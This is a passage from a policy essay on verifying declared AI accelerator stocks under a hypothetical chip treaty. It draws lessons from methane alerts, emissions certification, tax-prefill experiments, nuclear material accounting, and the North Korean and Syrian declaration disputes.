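UNEP's *An Eye on Methane 2025* (2025) reports that governments had answered 1 percent of alerts by late 2024 and a little over 12 percent a year later. The latest global share, reported in July 2026 in Global Issues' *Satellites can now spot methane leaks in real time* (2026), is 13 percent. By then UNEP had sent more than 5,000 alerts to 33 countries. It wants countries to answer 80 percent by 2030. According to Business News This Week's *UNEP, nations show real progress on reducing methane emissions* (2026), thirteen countries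 had reached 80 percent by November, nine of them answering every alert, and UNEP had confirmed repairs or other fixes at 46 major sources. The global share can stay low despite this because some of the countries with the most leaks answer few of their alerts.

The IEA calls the detections "very rarely wrong", so error does not explain the silence. The number of messages does not explain it either. UNEP notified governments of 2,203 methane plumes in the part of 2025 that its annual report covers. New START generated about as many messages in a full year, but the United States and Russia had staff waiting to receive them.

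Naming a contact to receive the alerts seems to make a country much more likely to answer them. By early 2026, 24 countries had named one, and the IEA found that they had responded to alerts about nearly a third of leak sources. Fourteen countries had received alerts without naming a contact. Their response rate was 2 percent, and nine of them had answered none. The comparison probably overstates the effect, because a government that names a contact is likely to be more willing to answer anyway.

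Naming a contact is also not enough to get alerts answered. The United States had named one by 2025, but its response rate was 2 percent, according to the campaign group Earthworks, citing UNEP. Turkmenistan has done better after years of criticism. It answered about 20 percent of the 192 alerts it received in a year and has repaired eight major leaks since November 2024, according to the National Herald's *Turkmenistan begins fixing methane mega-leaks after years of scrutiny & criticism*. Satellite data showed in 2023 that Turkmenistan had more very large leaks than any other country, and the attention encouraged its government to work with the UN.

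UNEP used to alert governments to each plume that a satellite saw, so a single faulty pipe could produce many messages. Since 2025 it has grouped plumes by source, which shows officials how often each site leaks. Under a chip agreement, a failed pump should likewise produce one notice, however many daily readings show the gap.

### Which notices get answers

Across the four systems, governments seem to answer when an agreement obliges them to, when a particular office handles the message, and when they would lose something by staying silent. New START met all three conditions for 12 years. No agreement obliges governments to answer methane alerts, and many countries have no office to handle them. The health regulations impose a duty and a deadline, but as the Tanzanian case shows, a government may meet them with a reply that nobody can check. The mailbox avoids unanswered questions because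 the operator supplies its answer before anyone asks.

These causes are hard to separate. Acting on a methane alert means spending money on repairs that benefit the whole world, whereas a missile notice costs a government almost nothing and gives it information about a rival. A notice about missing chips would probably fall in between. Answering is easy for an honest state with a broken pump and spares it an inspection, but any answer would hurt a state that has moved the chips.

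The experience with methane is also relevant to the deadline. The IEA proposes a voluntary timetable that depends on the size of the leak and whether the site has leaked before. On the urgent track, an official has 24 hours to open a case and another 24 hours to contact the operator, who then has ten days to find the source and return a form. The government would have a written explanation after 12 days, but 1,400 missing H100s could finish a prohibited run more than three days before that.

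A data center should be able to answer much faster, since it has technicians in the building, while a leaking pipeline may be hours from the nearest town. But 72 hours is still tight for a government that wants to verify the operator's account before signing it. The agreement could allow 24 hours for an acknowledgement and 72 hours for the signed answer with serial numbers. It could also allow more time if the state let inspectors in immediately. The IEA chose its size limits so that the largest quarter of observed leaks would count as urgent. Negotiators could similarly run the chip feed for a few months without obligations, see how often ordinary sites lose 5 percent of their chips, and adjust the trigger before it takes effect.

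### When silence counts as consent

The simplest rule would be to treat silence as consent. If a state did not answer a notice within 72 hours, the feed's figure would become its declared figure. Governments could accept this rule in advance by ratifying the agreement.

If the count falls, however, the rule would reward cheating. In the example, the state would have declared 20,000 chips on Sunday and 18,600 on Thursday without signing anything, and it would no longer have to account for the other 1,400. A state's failure to object should therefore be able to raise the number of chips it answers for, but never lower it. If the feed showed 21,400 and the state did not object, it would answer for 21,400. If the feed showed 18,600, it would still answer for 20,000, and the verification body would record 1,400 as unaccounted for until somebody found them or the state explained their absence.

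An unanswered notice would also be weak evidence of guilt, because the office might have lost power or the person on duty might have missed the message. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could either presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate or treat the refusal itself as a procedural breach. The procedural breach is the better choice for a missed deadline, because anyone can establish it from the date. Presuming hidden training would repeat the mistake of Resolution 1441 by treating a lack of proof as proof.

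The consequence could still be prompt. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can request a challenge inspection of another member's territory, and it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the organization's executive council vote against it within 12 hours. In a chip agreement, a missed deadline could likewise start an inspection that only a large majority could stop. The United States and China would each have to give up the power to block inspections of their own sites, and they may well refuse. Even if they agreed, states might not use the procedure. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

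A state could also cheat by answering every notice on time with "explain" and never bringing the chips back. The date in its answer should therefore be binding. If the 1,040 chips in the example had not reported by the following Monday, the verification body would send inspectors to count them, and the state could not use the same explanation again.

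## Signing figures that a machine produced

A government could also use software to write the register. Operators would send data feeds to the national authority, a program would combine them into a draft listing every site, chip type and serial number, and an official would sign the draft every 90 days. This would remove most of the paperwork of a quarterly declaration. The register would bind the state as firmly as one written by its staff, because an authorized official would still have signed it on the state's behalf. But the signature would be useful to other governments only if the official had to find something out before signing, since signing whatever the program produces adds no information.

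American power plants have worked under a law of this kind since the 1990s, and economists have studied how people behave when someone else fills in their tax forms.

### What a power plant's representative certifies

The US Acid Rain Program, which Congress created in 1990, limits power plants' emissions of sulfur dioxide (SO2), a gas that comes mainly from burning coal. A plant must give up one allowance for every ton it emits. It can sell the allowances it does not need, so it could profit by leaving tons out of its reports.

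Instruments in the smokestack measure the gas, and software turns the readings into hourly figures that nobody approves one by one. Under a rule reprinted in J. J. Keller's *Quarterly reports* (2023), the plant sends these figures to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) by direct computer transfer within 30 days of the end of each quarter.

The EPA may act on a submission only if a "designated representative", a named person chosen by the plant's owners and operators, has signed it. *§ 72.21 Submissions*, in the US government's online edition of its regulations (eCFR), gives the required wording. The representative certifies "under penalty of law" that he or she has personally examined the document. Based on questioning the people primarily responsible for obtaining the information, the representative also certifies that it is "to the best of my knowledge and belief true, accurate,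 and complete". False statements and omissions can lead to a fine or imprisonment.

Personal examination can't achieve much. A boiler that runs all quarter produces about 2,190 hourly readings of SO2 concentration, and reading them would not show whether the instrument was accurate, so the inquiry matters more. For each quarterly report, the representative must make a "reasonable inquiry" of the staff whose job is to ensure that the plant monitors all its emissions "correctly and fully". The representative then states whether the plant recorded the data by the prescribed methods, and affirms that the formulas and equipment codes in the report match current operating conditions.

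So the certificate is mainly a statement about how the plant produced the figures. A representative who signs it without asking anyone has made a false statement even if every figure in the report is correct, but one who asked the right people and received false answers has not lied.

The company remains responsible for the figures its representative submits. On appointment, the representative certifies that every owner and operator will be "fully bound" by his or her submissions, according to the eCFR. The representative is personally responsible for the inquiry. A chip agreement could divide responsibility in the same way, with the state answering to the other parties for the register and a named official answering under national law for having checked it.

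### Testing the instruments

The representative can sign with some confidence because other rules require the plant to test its instruments. J. J. Keller also reprints the testing schedule. Every day, the plant feeds gas of a known concentration into the instrument and checks the reading against it. In a separate linearity check, it repeats this with several concentrations to see whether the instrument is accurate across its range. Once or twice a year, testers measure the emissions in the stack by a different method while the plant's own system is running, and compare the two results. The plant must log any adjustment that changes how the system records emissions and explain it in writing.

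The yearly comparison is the most demanding test because it covers everything from the probe in the stack to the software that calculates the result. A chip feed would need a similar test. Nvidia's daily cryptographic check establishes that a chip is genuine, but not that the total for a building is right. To check the total, someone would have to count the accelerators in a hall by hand and compare the number with the feed's figure for the same hour.

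### Filling in the missing hours

A plant still emits when its monitor is broken. The operator must supply substitute figures for every hour in which the plant burns fuel without a valid reading, according to the eCFR. If the operator could enter zero instead, a broken monitor would save it money.

The value a plant substitutes for missing SO2 data depends on the length of the gap and the monitor's reliability, according to eCFR's *§ 75.33 Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate*. Reliability is the percentage of operating hours with valid data over roughly the past year of operation. For a short gap in a reliable record, the plant enters the average of the hour before and the hour after. For longer gaps or less reliable monitors, it enters a higher figure taken from the last 720 hours of valid data. If reliability is below 80 percent, the plant must enter the highest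 concentration it could emit.

Suppose a monitor reads 390 parts per million (ppm) just before it fails and 410 just after, so the average is 400. In the previous 720 valid hours, 90 percent of the readings were at or below 500 ppm, 95 percent were at or below 550, and the highest was 600. The maximum potential concentration is 2,000 ppm. If 400 ppm corresponds to 2 tons of SO2 an hour, the plant has to report the following amounts:

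| Monitor's record | 6-hour gap | 30-hour gap |
|---|---|---|
| Valid data for 95 percent of hours or more | 400 ppm, 12 tons | 500 ppm, 75 tons |
| 90 to 95 percent | 400 ppm, 12 tons | 550 ppm, 82.5 tons |
| 80 to 90 percent | 600 ppm, 18 tons | 600 ppm, 90 tons |
| Below 80 percent | 2,000 ppm, 60 tons | 2,000 ppm, 300 tons |

If the plant really emitted 400 ppm throughout, the true amounts are 12 and 60 tons. A 30-hour gap would therefore cost a plant with a good record 15 extra allowances, and one with a very poor record 240. The EPA does not have to prove that anyone broke the monitor on purpose. The operator needs the extra allowances either way, so it has a reason to repair the instrument quickly and perhaps to install a backup.

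The rule is lenient about short gaps, so a plant could use them to hide emissions. A plant with a good record can lose up to 24 hours of data at a time and still report the neutral average. If it switched off its pollution controls during a six-hour gap and emitted 2,000 ppm, it would report 12 tons instead of 60. The representative of a plant with such controls must therefore also certify that the controls were working properly whenever the plant used substitute data, and that the substitute data do not systematically understate its emissions. No instrument can provide that assurance while the monitor is down, so it has to come from the representative, who can be jailed for lying.

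A chip agreement should not copy the 24-hour allowance, because about 11,700 H100s could finish a run at the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in that time. It could more easily adopt the principle that a gap in the data should never help the party responsible for it. The software that drafts a register would need this principle, because some chips will be disconnected on the day it counts them. The draft register should also mark every substituted figure, so that the official can see which parts nobody measured.

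### Tax returns that arrive filled in

A signer may also behave differently when a figure is already filled in. Fochmann, Mueller and Overesch (2021), in *Less cheating?*, tested this in a laboratory at the University of Cologne with 213 participants, most of them undergraduates. Participants earned money over six rounds by finding pairs of numbers that add up to ten. They then filed a tax return with one field for each round and paid 25 percent of whatever they declared. The chance of an audit was 30 percent, and anyone caught paid twice the evaded tax. Hiding one euro of income saved 25 cents in tax and cost an average of 15 cents in penalties, so participants could expect to gain 10 cents for each euro they hid.

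The researchers gave some participants a blank return and others a pre-filled one. Participants could change any entry, and they knew their true income.

| Return | Participants | Share of true income declared |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | 42 | 72.2% |
| Filled in correctly | 43 | 87.7% |
| Too low in three of the six fields | 64 | 71.1% in those fields |
| Too high in three of the six fields | 64 | 91.9% in those fields |

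A correct draft made people more honest, probably because cheating meant deleting a true number and typing a false one. A draft that was too low removed the whole benefit. When the draft was too high, people declared about as much as with a correct one, and the difference between 87.7 and 91.9 percent was not statistically significant.

Participants corrected errors that hurt them far more thoroughly than errors that helped them. They lowered 92 percent of the entries that overstated their income, but raised only 67 percent of those that understated it and lowered another 27 percent further. The low entries understated income by 52 percent on average, and the corrections made up less than half of that.

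The size of the error also mattered. When an entry understated the true amount by less than half, the average correction was close to zero. Fochmann and colleagues conclude that people kept small errors in their favor. However, participants left only 6 percent of all the low entries untouched, so some people probably raised the figure while others lowered it. Either way, the small errors remained in the totals.

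The benefit of a correct draft came mostly from people who said that cheating on taxes is rarely or never justifiable. They declared 97.5 percent of their income when given a correct draft and 72.6 percent when given a blank return. Among the rest, the shares were 83.8 and 69.4 percent, but that group was too small to rule out chance as the cause of the difference.

Mueller ran a follow-up with 158 participants in which half of each return was blank. People were more honest in fields prefilled with correct entries than in the blank fields, while wrong entries made no difference. *Combating overreporting of deductions in tax returns* (Fochmann, Hechtner and colleagues, 2021) reports a separate experiment in which prefilling people's deductions also reduced evasion. Disallowing some deductions did not, because participants shifted their cheating to other items. A state that could no longer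 understate capacity at its connected data centers might similarly shift to understating it at sites without a feed.

### Income that someone else has reported

In these experiments, the draft had no effect on the chance of an audit. A real tax office that fills in a return already has the data, so anyone who lowers a figure contradicts the office's records. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, studied this situation in Denmark, where employers, banks and others report much of people's income directly to the tax authority. The authority thoroughly audited a random half of a representative sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers and deliberately left the other half unaudited. The next year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

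Evasion was close to zero for income that third parties reported and substantial for income that people reported themselves. Earlier audits and the letters led people to declare more self-reported income but had no effect on the income that third parties reported, where there was almost nothing left to correct.

The researchers assigned the audits at random, but not the type of income. Wages differ from small-business earnings in many ways, so the gap may not be due to reporting alone. Still, it is very large, and the audits measured it. It suggests that most Danes were honest about their wages because a lie would not have worked, whereas the participants in Cologne responded only to how the form looked.

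The Danish result makes it very important who receives a chip register's data. If operators send their feeds only to the national authority, the register is closer to self-reported income, because the verification body has nothing to check it against. If the verification body receives its own copy, the state knows that the body will notice a lower figure.

Operators are also less independent than Danish employers. An employer usually has its own reason to report wages truthfully, because it deducts them from its taxable profit. A state-owned data center, or a private one with large government contracts, may want to hide chips as much as the government does. A better third party would be a chipmaker or a distributor abroad, whose sales records the state cannot edit.

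### What the official would have to check

Reading the draft would be almost useless, because an official cannot tell from a screen whether one of 500,000 serial numbers belongs to a real chip. The official would need evidence from outside the program that wrote the draft.

The most direct evidence is a count on site. Auditors check a warehouse in two directions: they pick items from the list and look for them on the shelves, then pick items from the shelves and look for them on the list. The second check finds omissions. If 2 percent of the chips at a site are missing from the register, a random sample of n chips from the floor will include at least one of them with a probability of

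1 − 0.98^n

If 2 percent of a site's chips are missing from the operator's list, an official who checks 149 chips at random has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them. If only 0.2 percent are missing, or 40 chips at a site of 20,000, the official needs a sample of about 1,500 for the same chance. The official's staff must choose the racks themselves, since the operator could steer them away from an unlisted hall.

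A floor count cannot reveal an unreported building, so the national authority would also have to compare the list of sites with sales and power records. It should also question the engineers who installed the software, and keep their names and answers. The Acid Rain certificate requires this kind of inquiry.

The official should also look at how the program sorts chips into clusters. Suppose one room holds three servers with eight H100s each, a cluster of 24, and a technician has labeled one server with the name of another building. The program counts one group of 16 and one of eight. Neither is above the draft's threshold, so the wrong label keeps all 24 chips out of the register.

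### Errors that an official might leave in

Such a mistake would suit many governments, since unregistered chips do not attract inspectors. A draft might also miss a new hall where the operator has not yet installed the software, or list a powerful chip as an older model. An official who noticed the error and corrected a figure that nobody had questioned would create work for the operator, the ministry and perhaps foreign inspectors. Leaving the figure alone would feel less like lying than typing a false number, and if someone discovered the error, the official could blame the software.

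Errors that overstate capacity would not last long. If an owner and a tenant both enrolled the same 1,000 chips, the register would show 2,000, and inspectors would look for 1,000 that did not exist. The national authority would remove the duplicates within days. The participants in Cologne were similarly thorough with entries that were too high.

The verification body could look for this pattern if the agreement required a log of every change officials made to the draft. A feed misses chips that are under repair, in storage or not yet connected, so honest corrections should mostly raise the count. If an authority had removed hundreds of duplicates over two years and never added a chip, inspectors should visit more often. The log alone would prove nothing, because a country with many rented servers may really have many duplicates.

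Negotiators could also make the draft err on the high side. For each site, the program could enter whichever is largest of the feed's count, the inspectors' last count and an estimate from sales records. The state would then have to give evidence for every chip it removed from the draft. This resembles the way the Acid Rain Program treats long gaps in data, and it has some support from the experiment, in which people given overstated returns declared 91.9 percent of their true income in the affected fields. But they also rated the tax system as less fair than people given correct returns did. Governments would probably resent having to disprove a deliberately high number, and a state with poor archives might be unable to.

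### From taxpayers to governments

The evidence about firms applies well to one part of a chip agreement, the relationship between operators and their own government. A state can license and inspect a data center company and prosecute its managers, much as it can with a power plant, so it could require each operator to name a representative who certifies the feed every quarter under penalty of law. A state that wanted an accurate register could do this without waiting for a treaty.

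The Acid Rain signature carries over much less well to the relationship between the state and the verification body. It works partly because a prosecutor can act on a false signature. An official who signed a false register on orders from above would face prosecution only by the government that gave the orders. The other parties could inspect, protest or stop cooperating, but they could not fine or jail anyone. It is also unclear from the program's record how much the signature contributes even domestically, because it has always been combined with the instrument tests and the substitution rules.

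The experiments are weaker evidence still. Students playing for about 19 euros are a poor model of a ministry of defense, and correct forms had their clearest effect on people who already disapproved of cheating. An accurate draft would hardly deter a government that planned to hide a cluster. Governments also decide in groups. Fochmann and Mueller tested the effect of this with another colleague in an experiment with 189 participants, who decided on an organization's tax return first alone, then by vote in groups of three after an anonymous chat, and then alone again. They declared significantly less in groups than they had alone, and arguments about risk came up most often in the chats. When they decided alone again, they declared more than the groups had but less than at first. Three students are a poor model of a cabinet too, but the result gives no reason to expect a committee to be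 more honest than one official.

The Danish finding probably applies best to governments, because it depends more on the risk of detection than on conscience. A government that cares about getting caught has the same reason as a taxpayer not to contradict a record that the other side already holds.

Personal certificates could still matter if a government ordered its operators to falsify their feeds, because it would need an engineer or manager at each site to sign a statement that he or she knew was false. Some might refuse, and others might keep copies. The draft treaty protects whistleblowers who report falsified declarations, but they would have to trust that protection while living under the government that ordered the falsification.

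## When the feed and the declaration disagree

A state can answer a notice in four ways, and "dispute" leaves the most to settle. For example, a government may insist that a site holds the 20,000 accelerators in its register while the feed shows 18,600. Until someone finds out which figure is right, the other parties need to know which one counts, who must produce evidence and who is responsible for the error. Negotiators should write those rules before the first dispute, when no government knows which side it will be on.

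### Six causes of a gap

| Cause | How it could produce a gap of 1,400 | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | Sensors or software miss working chips | A hand count finds all 20,000 |
| Delay | Chips left lawfully last week, and the register is a month old | A transfer notice and a delivery record at the new site |
| Differing definitions | The register includes broken and spare chips that a feed cannot see | The chips are in the storeroom |
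| Operator error | A clerk entered one delivery twice | Invoices, or the same serial numbers at two sites |
| Tampering | Someone blocks messages or alters readings | Broken seals, altered software, power use that does not fall |
| False declaration | Officials listed chips that they knew were elsewhere | The chips turn up at another address |

A single reading of 18,600 could result from any of the six causes, or from several at once. Differing definitions are the easiest cause to prevent. If the register listed idle chips separately, the software could compare the feed with only the working chips.

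Tampering and false declaration both hide chips, but different people may be at fault. An operator can block a sensor without telling its government. Officials can also sign a false figure while every sensor works properly, but the feed will then show a different figure. If the operator and officials cooperate, the feed and the declaration will agree, and there will be no discrepancy to investigate.

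### How many false alarms an agreement can bear

Even without faults or cheating, a daily count varies a little, so the verification body has to decide how large a gap to ignore. The cost of deciding badly grows with the number of tests:

false alarms a year = sites × tests a year × false-alarm rate

If the software tests each of 500 sites once a day, it runs 182,500 tests a year. A false-alarm rate of 1 percent would produce about 1,800 false alarms a year, or five a day. A rate of 0.01 percent would produce about 18 a year, or one every three weeks.

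False alarms also make any given alarm less likely to be genuine. Suppose two states a year remove chips from declared sites. At the 1 percent rate, only about one alarm in 900 would be genuine, even if the test caught both states. At the 0.01 percent rate, the test might catch only one of them, but about one alarm in 19 would be genuine. A government could not treat an alarm alone as proof of a violation at either rate.

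Reducing false alarms means missing more violations. Suppose the daily error at the 20,000-chip site follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100 chips, or 0.5 percent.

| | 1% false-alarm rate | 0.01% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gap that sets off an alarm | 233 chips | 372 chips |
| False alarms a year at 500 sites | About 1,800 | About 18 |
| Chance of an alarm on a given day if 300 chips are missing | 75% | 24% |
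| Missing chips needed for a 95% chance of an alarm that day | 397 | 536 |

Nuclear accountants have the same problem with "material unaccounted for", usually shortened to MUF:

MUF = (opening stock + additions − removals) − physical count

If nobody diverted material and the instruments were perfect, a plant's material unaccounted for (MUF) would be zero. In practice it is a few kilograms above or below zero, and sometimes much more. Suppose a plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures the total with a standard deviation of 1 percent, or 80 kilograms. If inspectors accept a 5 percent false-alarm rate and want a 95 percent chance of detecting a loss, the loss has to be about 3.3 standard deviations, or 264 kilograms. At the IAEA's figure of 8 kilograms per bomb, that is enough for 33 bombs.

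In 2003 Japan disclosed that its Tokai reprocessing plant had about 206 kilograms less plutonium than its accounts showed after some 25 years of operation. Officials attributed the gap to waste, radioactive decay and overestimates of how much plutonium the fuel had contained. Recalculation later cut it to about 59 kilograms, still enough for more than seven bombs. Nobody has shown that any plutonium left the plant, but the accounts alone could not have ruled it out, which is why the agency also uses cameras and seals.

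Chips are separate objects with serial numbers, so they are easier to account for than plutonium dissolved in acid, which can't be counted. Nuclear inspectors count sealed fuel assemblies in a similar way, and a single missing assembly needs an explanation. The uncertainty of 100 chips comes from the feed, so a careful count on site can remove it.

The verification body can also watch a small gap for a while before acting, because 300 H100s would need 39 days to reach the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP. If each day's error were independent of the last, the stricter test would have a 93 percent chance of detecting a 300-chip loss within ten days. The true chance would be lower because some errors last for days, such as those from a broken network switch. A sensible agreement could call for an alarm at once for a large gap and only after a week or two for a small one.

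### Which figure stands in the meantime

An agreement could give priority to the declaration, the feed or neither. The effect of that choice depends on whether there seem to be too few chips or too many.

| Rule | Feed shows 18,600 | Feed shows 21,400 |
|---|---|---|
| The declaration stands until someone disproves it | Others assume that all 20,000 chips are on site. The verification body needs other evidence before it can act. | Others ignore the extra 1,400 until someone proves that they exist. |
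| The feed stands until the state rebuts it | Others assume that 1,400 chips left without notice. The state must show where they are. | Others assume that the state has 1,400 undeclared chips. It must show that the feed counted some twice. |
| Neither prevails and an inquiry opens | Inspectors look for the silent chips. | Inspectors trace the unfamiliar serial numbers. |

If the declaration takes precedence over the feed, a faulty sensor cannot put an honest government in the wrong. But the evidence needed to disprove a false declaration is mostly inside a building that the state controls. If 1,400 H100s left that building on Sunday, they could finish a prohibited run the following week while the verification body was still waiting for satellite images or an informant.

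Giving priority to the feed puts the burden of proof on the state, which can let inspectors into the site. An honest state with 1,400 idle chips can disprove the reading in an afternoon. The rule is attractive for ordinary commercial sites, but it gives great power to anyone who can corrupt the feed, such as a hacker, a careless programmer at the chip maker or a rival intelligence service. At a military site, a government could clear itself only by admitting foreigners, so a rival might welcome a false alarm. The rule also assumes that the state cannot influence the feed. A state that can will make the feed match its register, and the false figure will go unchallenged.

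Under the third rule, the government signs its dispute by noon on Thursday and inspectors enter within 24 hours. The notice lists the serial numbers of the 1,400 silent chips, so inspectors can ask to see a random 100 of them instead of counting all 20,000 chips. If even 5 percent of the 1,400 were missing, the sample would have a more than 99 percent chance of including at least one missing chip. If inspectors found any missing, the other parties would still have about three days before the run could finish.

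An inquiry can take a long time, however, and a state that has moved the chips benefits from delay. The agreement therefore has to separate the burden of producing evidence from the burden of proving a breach. The state should have to show the chips by a fixed date, because only it can, but the other parties should still have to prove any accusation that it trained a prohibited model.

International law has some precedent for this. In 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and Britain could not collect evidence there without Albania's consent. In the Corfu Channel case (1949), the International Court of Justice held that Albania's control of its territory did not shift the burden of proof, but the court allowed Britain to rely more freely on inference and circumstantial evidence. It concluded that Albania must have known about the minefield. A state that refused to show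 1,400 chips would similarly invite inferences about where they were.

### North Korea's plutonium report

North Korea is the clearest case of measurements contradicting a signed declaration. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, but its safeguards agreement did not take effect until April 1992. On May 4 it sent the IAEA its initial report, declaring about 90 grams of plutonium, far less than a bomb needs. It said that it had separated the plutonium from damaged fuel rods in a single campaign.

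Inspectors arrived later that month to check the report. They wiped surfaces in the plant at Yongbyon where technicians had handled plutonium, and they took samples of waste. Laboratories of the agency and the United States analyzed them. The analysts could estimate when North Korea had separated the plutonium, because one form of it, plutonium-241, steadily turns into americium-241 with a half-life of 14.3 years. Chemical separation removes the americium and so resets the clock. After t years, the ratio of new americium to remaining plutonium-241 is

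2^(t/14.3) − 1

The ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 is about 5 percent one year after separation, 10 percent after two years and 16 percent after three. The samples from North Korea pointed to at least three separation campaigns, in 1989, 1990 and 1991, whereas a single campaign should have given one date. The plutonium in the waste also had a different composition from the plutonium that North Korea had presented, so the two could not have come from the same batch.

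The samples showed that North Korea had more plutonium than it had declared, but not whether the difference was grams or kilograms. Inspectors could have worked that out from the missing waste. American satellite photographs showed two places near the plant that seemed to hold nuclear waste, one of which North Korea had apparently disguised. North Korea told the agency that both were military sites with no connection to its nuclear program and refused access.

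On February 9, 1993, Blix requested a special inspection, a visit to places outside the declared ones. Later that month he showed the satellite photographs to the agency's governing board, which called on North Korea to admit the inspectors. On March 12 North Korea announced it would leave the treaty. On April 1 the board found that North Korea was not complying with its safeguards agreement and that the agency could not verify that no material had gone to weapons. The board referred the case to the UN Security Council, almost eleven months after the initial report.

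The IAEA established that North Korea's declared history could not be true, asked for the evidence that would explain the difference, and reported the refusal. It never replaced North Korea's 90 grams with its own figure. This followed the third rule, and the board did not have to claim that North Korea had built a bomb. The Security Council's response was much weaker. In May it called on North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal but imposed no penalty, and China and Pakistan abstained.

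In 1992, the agency could estimate the age of plutonium by analyzing the material itself. An accelerator holds no comparable record of past training runs, so a chip inquiry would lack this kind of evidence unless an agreement required logs that the owner could not edit.

### Syria's repeated amendments

Inspectors doubted Syria's chemical weapons declaration for more than a decade but could not replace it. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. It also declared 26 locations with 46 facilities, according to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, the convention's inspection body (OPCW, 2025).

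The inspectors verified the destruction of the chemicals removed from Syria in 2014 and of all 27 production facilities that Syria had declared. But they doubted the declaration itself, and since 2014 they have raised 26 issues with it and resolved seven. The other 19 involve large quantities of chemical agents and munitions that Syria may not have declared, according to OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026).

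The Syrian government responded by amending the list. *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021), published on Al-Bab, a website about Arab politics, counted 17 amendments by September 2021 and attributed them to investigators' discoveries. According to UN News (2025), Syria had made 20 amendments by the time President Bashar al-Assad lost power in December 2024, and none had satisfied the inspectors. One unresolved issue concerned an underground site that Syria had declared as a former production facility. In July 2021 Syria reported that Israeli missiles had struck the site a month earlier, and the inspectors then sent three letters.

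A second kind of evidence came from the use of the weapons. By 2020 investigators had concluded that the Syrian air force carried out two sarin attacks on Ltamenah in 2017, according to Al-Bab's *OPCW chief meets Syrian leader for chemical weapons talks* (2025). Syria had therefore either kept undeclared sarin or resumed production, so the attacks alone did not prove that its 2013 declaration was incomplete. In July 2020 the organization's executive council gave Syria 90 days to declare where it had made and stored the weapons and to resolve the open issues. Syria did neither, and in April 2021 the member states suspended several of its rights, including its vote.

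After Assad's fall, the new authorities let inspectors in. The inspectors had information about more than 100 further locations that might have been part of the chemical weapons program. In May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. Abdulghany, a Syrian human rights advocate, puts the number of munitions at more than 70 in *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?* He writes that inspectors had long suspected fraud but lacked material proof.

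In June, Syria corrected the declaration it had inherited by adding a production facility, two storage facilities and munitions, Arab News reported. It regained its rights on July 9. In August, inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first munitions destroyed under their supervision in Syria since 2014.

Syria's chemical weapons declaration may still be incomplete. The Syrian state news agency SANA reported in *منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية تشيد بتعاون سوريا في تدمير أسلحة* that early in November a team identified what was probably equipment for making or using chemical weapons. Some evidence has also been lost despite Syria's cooperation. Syria's army opened an investigation after 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a location near Aleppo that the authorities had reported to the inspectors.

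Syria's new government did not make the false declaration, but the OPCW holds that the country's legal obligations remain valid when the government changes. This is a practical advantage of a declaration that belongs to a state. The inspectors could ask the new ministers to correct the 2013 document, and the ministers had a reason to do so because they wanted the country's rights back.

A chip agreement should not copy the unlimited right to amend declarations. Governments need room to correct honest mistakes, but that right let Syria wait for inspectors to find something, add it to the list and leave the rest out. An agreement could treat voluntary corrections as routine. If a correction came after a notice or an inspection, the state would also have to explain how it had missed the chips and search for others of the same kind. A second unexplained correction could trigger an inquiry into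 the whole register.

It was fair of the inspectors to say they could not consider Syria's declaration "accurate and complete". But that finding could stand indefinitely, and Syria kept most of the benefits of membership for more than seven years. The inquiry needed a deadline after which the state would face consequences for any unresolved issue.

### Measuring and judging

An inspection body that reports a violation becomes a party to the dispute. When the UN Security Council discussed the finds of May 2026, Russia's delegate objected that the organization seemed quick to assign blame and said it had "long ago compromised itself", according to Eurasia Review's *Syria*. Britain's delegate saw the same finds as further proof of Assad's deception.

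The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996) separates measurement from judgment. The treaty has never entered into force, but most of its planned network of more than 300 monitoring stations and laboratories already operates. The stations monitor for explosions underground, in the sea and in the air, and sample the atmosphere for radioactive particles. A data center in Vienna combines the readings, estimates where and when each event happened, and screens out those that look like earthquakes or other non-nuclear events. It passes the results and the raw data to the member states, which under the treaty make the final judgment on what each event was.

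A 1997 event shows why drafters wanted caution. On August 16, seismic stations recorded a small shock near Russia's Arctic test site on Novaya Zemlya. Some American officials suspected a nuclear test, which Russia denied. Closer analysis placed the shock under the Kara Sea, about 130 kilometers from the test site. In November, a panel of outside experts convened by the CIA concluded that the shock was not a nuclear explosion. If the data center had been required to announce a verdict in August, it might have made a false accusation or lost credibility by refusing to answer.

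For chips, the verification body could likewise report the gap, its history and any cause it had confirmed, and leave governments to decide whether it was a breach. The draft treaty partly allows this already, since the United States and China receive all the data unfiltered. But those two would then be judging each other, and smaller countries without their own analysts would mostly follow an ally. Under the test-ban treaty, an on-site inspection also needs the votes of at least 30 of the 51 members of its executive council, so governments would have to agree that an event looked suspicious before anyone could inspect the site.

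A chip dispute allows a better division of work between the verification body and governments, because inspectors can count the accelerators in a hall, while whether a tremor was a bomb can remain a matter of interpretation for months. The body could state as a fact that its inspectors had found 18,600 accelerators and had not found the other 1,400. Governments would decide what the absence meant and what to do about it.

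### Who answers for the error

Once the cause of a disagreement is known, someone has to be held responsible. Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility (2001), a state is responsible for conduct that breaches its obligations and is legally attributable to it. The acts of ministries, armed forces and other state bodies count as the state's own, even when officials exceed their orders. A company's acts count only in special cases, such as when the state directs or controls them or adopts them as its own, and state ownership alone is not enough.

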